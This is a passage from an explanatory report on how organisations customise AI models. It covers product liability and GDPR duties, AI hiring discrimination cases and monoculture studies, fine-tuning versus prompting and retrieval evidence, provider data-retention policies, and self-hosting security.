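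Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act to determine what counts as a substantial modification, so that every new provider would also be a new manufacturer. The effect would depend on how courts decided who was a provider. Under the one-third threshold in the European Commission's guidelines, almost no company that fine-tuned a model would become its manufacturer in this way. An injured customer might then have to sue the original provider, which could argue that the model was safe when supplied. But courts need not use that threshold, because the Commission limits its guidelines to the AI Act. An organisation may also be the manufacturer of a product it has not modified if it presents the product under its own name.

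Hacker and Holweg propose dividing responsibility by giving the base model and the modified one the same tests. If each model gave 1,000 answers, and dangerous advice appeared in none of the base model's but in 30 from the insurer's version, the insurer would be responsible. If both models gave 30 dangerous answers, the original provider would be responsible. If the base model gave 30 and the insurer's version gave 90, both companies might be liable, and the customer could claim the full amount from either.

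This works only while someone can still run the base model, but providers withdraw old models. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a store where providers could voluntarily deposit their original models. If a provider had not deposited its model, a court would presume in a dispute that the provider was responsible, unless the provider proved otherwise. This presumption would need new legislation.

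National law covers many of the harms that the directive leaves out, including discrimination and defamation. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google had to act once it knew that its automatic search suggestions were defaming someone. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to organisations that customise language models. They would hold the original provider liable for discrimination only if its own model discriminated in the same or a very similar way. Many base models already disfavour disabled candidates, so a provider could not always attribute such bias to the insurer's archive.

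### Personal data in the weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to the insurer, whatever happens to the AI Act's deadlines. Regulators have disagreed about whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, took a more cautious view in Opinion 28/2024.

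The Board concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data through ordinary questions, considering all the means people are reasonably likely to use. The extraction experiments support this view, so the insurer cannot assume that an adapter trained on customers' letters is anonymous.

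If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it or restrict the model's use. The Board also accepts that a regulator may order the company to delete the training data or the model itself, if proportionate. An organisation that uses someone else's model should make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully.

When a customer has a right to erasure, the insurer may have to retrain the adapter as well as delete her letter. But the GDPR lets a company keep data it needs for a legal claim. The insurer could argue for keeping a locked copy of the March adapter until it settles the rejected applicant's case, while removing the customer's letter from the training data for the adapter in daily use.

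The applicant may also have a right to an explanation under the GDPR, which generally restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. These rules may therefore still apply when a recruiter makes the final decision but routinely accepts the model's score.

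In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that a company must explain intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied. It suggested that the company might do this by showing how much different personal data would have changed the result. Rerunning the March model without the applicant's career gap would show how much the gap affected the result.

### Discrimination claims and deletion orders in the United States

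In the United States, existing discrimination law covers hiring decisions that involve AI. The best-known case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using Workday's recruitment software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday argued that it was not his prospective employer. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of the hiring decision to its software.

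In May 2025, the court also allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. Employers remain responsible for their own hiring even if a supplier is also liable as their agent.

These claims rely on disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effect, even if nobody meant to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue.

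State and city rules differ considerably:

| Place | In force | Main rule for AI in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit, with a published summary and notice to candidates |
| California | October 2025 | Discrimination rules cover automated decisions; employers keep the related data for four years |
| Illinois | January 2026 | Bans AI use with a discriminatory effect; employers must tell people that they use it |
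| Texas | January 2026 | Bans AI systems intended to discriminate; unequal effects alone do not prove intent |

If the insurer's archive had produced an unintentional bias against disabled applicants, those applicants would have a much stronger claim under the Illinois rule than under the Texas one. Under California's retention period, the March record would also be kept well past November.

US regulators have also made companies delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models developed with users' photos. A year later, a settlement required the diet company WW to delete models built with data it had unlawfully collected from children. Neither case involved fine-tuning a language model. A company that had kept its adapters separate could comply most easily with a similar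 order.

### What a contract can shift

AI model suppliers often promise to cover some legal claims against their customers, especially copyright claims, but exclude claims that arise from a customer's own data or modifications. A customer that fine-tunes a model can therefore lose part of this protection. Customers may also have to compensate the supplier if they break the terms of use.

The European Union's 2026 amendments made contracts more important. When an organisation turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier is no longer the legal provider of that system. The supplier must still give the new provider adequate technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and allow access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. If the terms of the insurer's assistant prohibited this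 change, the insurer could take on all the duties for the shortlist without a right to the supplier's help.

A separate provision requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will share. This covers suppliers of general-purpose models, even those that are free to download. It does not contain the same exception, and it is unclear which rule prevails if a supplier forbids recruitment and the customer uses the model for it anyway. Breaking either rule can lead to a fine. Both take effect with the other high-risk duties, so the insurer should negotiate for information and access before December 2027. It could ask for notice of model changes, access to the base model for comparison, and copies of any logs that only the supplier holds.

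Such terms bind only the companies that agree to them. Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract cannot limit what an injured person may claim, and the insurer's agreement with its supplier cannot remove an applicant's right to sue for discrimination. The agreement can only determine how the two companies share the cost. If the applicant won €50,000 from the insurer and the agreement capped the supplier's contribution at its yearly fee of €20,000, the insurer would pay at least €30,000 itself, even if most of the bias came from the base model.

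## Should organisations customise models this deeply?

Most organisations can probably get what they need from prompts and retrieval. Fine-tuning still works better for narrow, repetitive tasks, and deeper training may be worth its cost for material that no general model was trained on. The choice also affects who holds an organisation's data and how many firms depend on the same model.

### The arguments for each approach

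Mistral makes the commercial case for deep customisation. Its head of product, Elisa Salamanca, told VentureBeat that existing models "can get you very far", but that every competitor can use them too. Her examples involve material missing from general models' training data. A public institution wanted to fill gaps in damaged ancient manuscripts, and the telecoms company Ericsson wanted to translate old code written in an internal language. Hedge funds wanted models that could interpret their own quantitative languages, which they keep off outside servers.

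Salamanca also described companies whose products broke when a provider released a wordier model. An organisation that trains and runs its own model decides when that model changes. It can also build in its own rules and values. A religious charity and a secular one might want different answers to questions about the end of life. Mistral sells this kind of training, and Salamanca's examples do not show what careful prompting would have achieved.

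Advocates of light customisation reply that today's base models follow long instructions well, and that staff can read a prompt and change it in minutes. Similarly, *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) argues that with retrieval a company can add knowledge by updating a database, whereas fine-tuning captures only what the company knew at the time of training.

Other critics worry that if everyone takes this advice, thousands of firms will write different prompts for the same few models, and each model's mistakes and prejudices will recur at every firm that uses it. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending across a sector.

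### Does fine-tuning still beat a good prompt?

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) compares the two approaches on 13 classification tasks, using the same labelled examples for both. In the light approach, software used the labels to find better-worded questions for a model named Jev and to calibrate its answers. This made up for a median of 72 per cent of the shortfall in Jev's score when it had no examples. Fine-tuning an older, smaller type of language model made up for 59 per cent, and training a LoRA adapter for a Qwen model with 27 billion weights made up for 97 per cent.

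The adapter's lead over the light approach is less certain than it looks, because the 95 per cent interval for the light approach runs from 41 to 97 per cent and the adapter used a different base model, which may explain some of the difference. The light approach also needs no training hardware.

Optimising a prompt with labelled examples still carries over bias from the labels. If the insurer's software searched for the question that best reproduced its recruiters' decisions, it would favour questions that reproduced their prejudices. But someone could read the chosen question and notice that it asked about career gaps, which nobody could do by reading an adapter's weights.

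Fine-tuning works best when a small model repeats one well-defined task. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models labelled grammar better than prompted frontier models (the most capable available). GPT-5.4 needed a 3,810-token prompt that explained 34 grammatical concepts. A fine-tuned model with 0.8 billion weights learned the concepts from examples and could work without the long prompt, although a larger fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights still used it. If the insurer used a prompt that long to sort 100,000 letters a month, the model would process 381 million tokens of instructions every month.

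Small models are also cheaper to run. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a chip for running language models, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70 per cent of the calls that three systems for building AI agents make to large models.

Fine-tuning has a smaller advantage when a task calls for judgement. In *When Rubrics Change* (2026), a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 47.0 per cent of essays correctly, compared with 53.2 per cent for GPT-5 with only a prompt. Fine-tuning greatly improved the Llama model, but choosing a stronger model helped more.

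Narrow training can also make a model worse at related work. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) found that fine-tuning improved results only in the subjects covered by the training data. A model trained only to identify what customers wanted began to answer "yes" too often, and its accuracy on a broader test fell from 81.4 to 74.9 per cent. Training the insurer's shared adapter to sort letters could likewise cause it to answer "yes" too often when it is used for the shortlist.

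Automated prompt writing may narrow fine-tuning's lead further. *RLPE* (2026) describes a model with 9 billion weights that reads another model's past attempts at a task and writes a reusable prompt for it. These prompts worked better than those written by frontier models or existing optimisation tools. The organisation can inspect the prompt, and the weights of the model that uses it don't change.

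Most of these comparisons are between a small fine-tuned model and a larger prompted one. They show that fine-tuning can save money, but they give little evidence of whether it would improve the strongest models of late 2026.

### Does knowledge belong in the weights?

Retrieval usually adds facts more reliably than fine-tuning does. *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications* (2026) summarises several earlier comparisons. Ovadia and colleagues found that retrieval consistently beat training on plain documents in subjects including anatomy and physics. Soudani and colleagues found that retrieval's advantage was particularly large for obscure topics, which is encouraging for a company whose products rarely appear in public text. Balaguer and colleagues got the best results on agricultural questions by combining retrieval with fine-tuning.

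Fine-tuning is weak partly because a model can memorise a document's wording without learning to use its contents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) addresses this by generating a large amount of new text from a small collection of documents, then continuing a model's pre-training on that text. This raised the share of questions about the documents that a Llama model with 8 billion weights answered correctly from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent, without access to the documents during the test. The gain was more than 80 per cent of the gain from retrieval, and combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

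Medical exams are an exception. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found that a medically fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights did significantly better than a general one that could search textbook-style material. Retrieval did not significantly help either model. This may be because an exam question about a patient requires several facts and some reasoning, whereas a question about the excess for a burst pipe can be answered from a single passage in a policy booklet.

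Retrieval also has weaknesses with company documents. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that splitting documents into passages scatters the evidence, and that the search may miss some of it. If page 3 of an insurance policy covers water damage and page 40 excludes empty houses, an assistant that receives only page 3 will give the wrong answer about an empty house. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) describes a similar problem with private code, where a retrieved example can lead the model to use names that do not belong in the program it is writing.

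### Do shared models reject the same people everywhere?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, describe Kyle Behm, whose job applications kept failing. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected signs of his mental-health condition.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real applicants, analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. Software from the company pymetrics assessed the applicants by how they played online games. Among people who applied for ten positions, it recommended rejecting 4 per cent for all ten, more than chance would produce.

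A simplified calculation shows the size of the effect. On average, the software recommended against 41.8 per cent of applications. If each decision were independent and every position had this rejection rate, the share of people rejected for all of four positions would be

0.418⁴ ≈ 3 per cent

The actual share was 10 per cent. The researchers' own calculation, which allowed for each position's rejection rate, also found a significant excess.

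Customisation did not prevent this. pymetrics trained each client's models on gameplay from at least 50 of that client's current employees, and only 42 models served more than one company. But the models had much in common, because pymetrics used the same method for every client and reused an applicant's game results for up to 330 days. Firms that fine-tune the same base model might see a similar pattern, though this study did not involve language models.

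Some repeated rejections would happen without a shared supplier, because some applicants are weaker. To estimate how many, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if each company had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, so employers had fewer real differences to agree on. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the effect of sharing a supplier.

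The study also found that combining employers' results can hide discrimination. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, an impact ratio of 0.90. But in 10.6 per cent of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 and statistically significant. An insurer that buys screening software should therefore ask for results for its own vacancies as well as the supplier's average.

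Language models from different providers also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

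Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants:

| How 20 firms rank applicants | Applicants whom no firm interviews |
|---|---|
| Independently at random | About 0.3% |
| With randomly chosen language models | About 20% |
| With one shared model and the same job description | 75% |

The first and last figures follow from the set-up, since 0.75²⁰ is about 0.003 and a shared ranking always selects the same quarter. The middle figure comes from the models' scores for 60 real résumés. Exclusion therefore falls a great deal when firms do not all use the same model, but stays far above the level independent decisions would produce. Using different providers matters much less, since exclusion was only somewhat higher when every firm used a model from the same company than with randomly chosen models.

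Providers' own training seems to increase this agreement. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training. The share of candidates consistently turned down rose from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. After post-training, it ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups, mainly because of bias against older applicants. Post-training also made the models better at judging qualifications, so some of the extra agreement reflects merit.

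Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one, whichever algorithms employers use. Suppose three candidates compete for two jobs at different firms. A given candidate is left out in 2 of 6 possible cases if the firms share one random ranking, and in 12 of 36 if each firm has its own, so the chance is one in three either way.

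Their argument also explains a result from Kim and colleagues' simulation. When firms shared a model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination. They give more weight to the objection that a monoculture wastes information, because different algorithms can correct one another's mistakes and give unfamiliar types of candidate a chance.

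The dispute is partly about what counts as harm. Bommasani and colleagues measured who got past the first screening, while Hedden and Raghavan ask who finally gets a job. A shared model might leave total unemployment unchanged but still mark down the insurer's rejected applicant at every firm because of an illness. None of these studies measured how long applicants stayed out of work.

### The dispute over zero data retention

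Light customisation has its own privacy risk. When a provider runs the model, the provider's systems receive each question and any documents that retrieval adds. Many companies therefore want zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them.

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping business customers' exchanges with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it will miss the pattern. The company also wanted to detect criminals who were using customers' stolen login details.

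Many customers objected. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser who described an "almost allergic reaction". In July, the chief executives of Microsoft and the software company Palantir warned businesses that they could lose their know-how by relying on the leading AI developers. Both companies sell their own AI services. OpenAI and Anthropic say they do not train models on business customers' data without permission.

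OpenAI responded on 19 August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which promised to keep offering zero retention to eligible customers who connect its models to their own software. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across related exchanges. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option still under development, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a suspected problem. One exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for review because the law requires it to report them. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, the rollout began on 22 September.

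Anthropic announced a similar system in September. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic's software scans them for signs of misuse. Eligible customers could use Fable without retention until the system was ready. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reports that the first customers received it on 23 November and must keep prompts and answers on their own servers for 30 days.

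The two companies' positions are now close. Both let customers control the stored data, and both still run automated checks on it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic's system sends warnings to the customer, who must provide staff to deal with them. In both systems, the data still reaches the provider's computers while the model is answering, so an insurer that cannot allow this has to run a model itself.

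Some companies are moving in that direction. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that large customers had limited which models their employees could use, and for which tasks. Forlini describes growing interest in "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from running an open model in a rented cloud to owning the chips. The evidence for this shift comes mostly from executives and advisers speaking to reporters, so it is unclear how many companies have switched.

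### Is a self-hosted model safer?

If the insurer runs its own model, it has one fewer outside company to worry about, but it becomes responsible for security. It has to install updates, control logins, protect the stored weights and watch for attacks. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that companies are "trading control for responsibility". They also lose the provider's monitoring, which might have detected a stolen password.

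A simple configuration mistake can expose a self-hosted model to the internet. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) scanned devices at the edges of networks, such as routers, for Ollama, a popular program for running open models. It confirmed one exposed installation. Routers rarely run language models, so according to the paper, this result doesn't show that exposure is rare elsewhere.

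Anyone who finds such an installation may be able to list its models and send them requests. If a model contained an adapter trained on customers' letters, the intruder could try to extract memorised details without breaking into the insurer's document store. The paper recommends accepting connections only from the same machine where possible and requiring a login for any remote access.

There is little evidence on which arrangement leads to fewer breaches. A bank with an experienced security team may well reduce its exposure by self-hosting, but a small company that installs a model on an office computer could easily increase its own, even though it sends no data to an AI provider.

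### Comparing the methods

| Method | Main benefit | Reversibility | Inspectability | Data risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Quick changes; can rival some fine-tuned models at classification | Restore the earlier text | Staff can read the instructions, but need tests to see their effects | A hosted model's provider processes every exchange and may store it |
| Retrieval | Current facts from the organisation's own documents | Correct or remove a document | Staff can check which passages the model received | Passages go to whoever runs the model; wrong permissions can expose files |
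| Adapter | Accuracy and low running costs on narrow, repeated tasks | Remove the adapter; retrain it to take out one record | Staff can read the training data, but can judge what the model learned only by testing | The adapter may memorise records; a hosted service also receives the training data |
| Deep training | Unfamiliar languages, formats and specialist subjects | Return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the work | Much more data to check and more behaviour to test | More records may enter the weights, although all the data can stay in-house |

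An organisation that combines these methods takes on the risks of each. If the insurer trained an adapter to write in its house style and used retrieval for policy details, it would have to protect both the letters used to train the adapter and the documents the model retrieves. Describing the style in a system prompt instead would avoid the risk to the letters, so the insurer should test that option before training an adapter.
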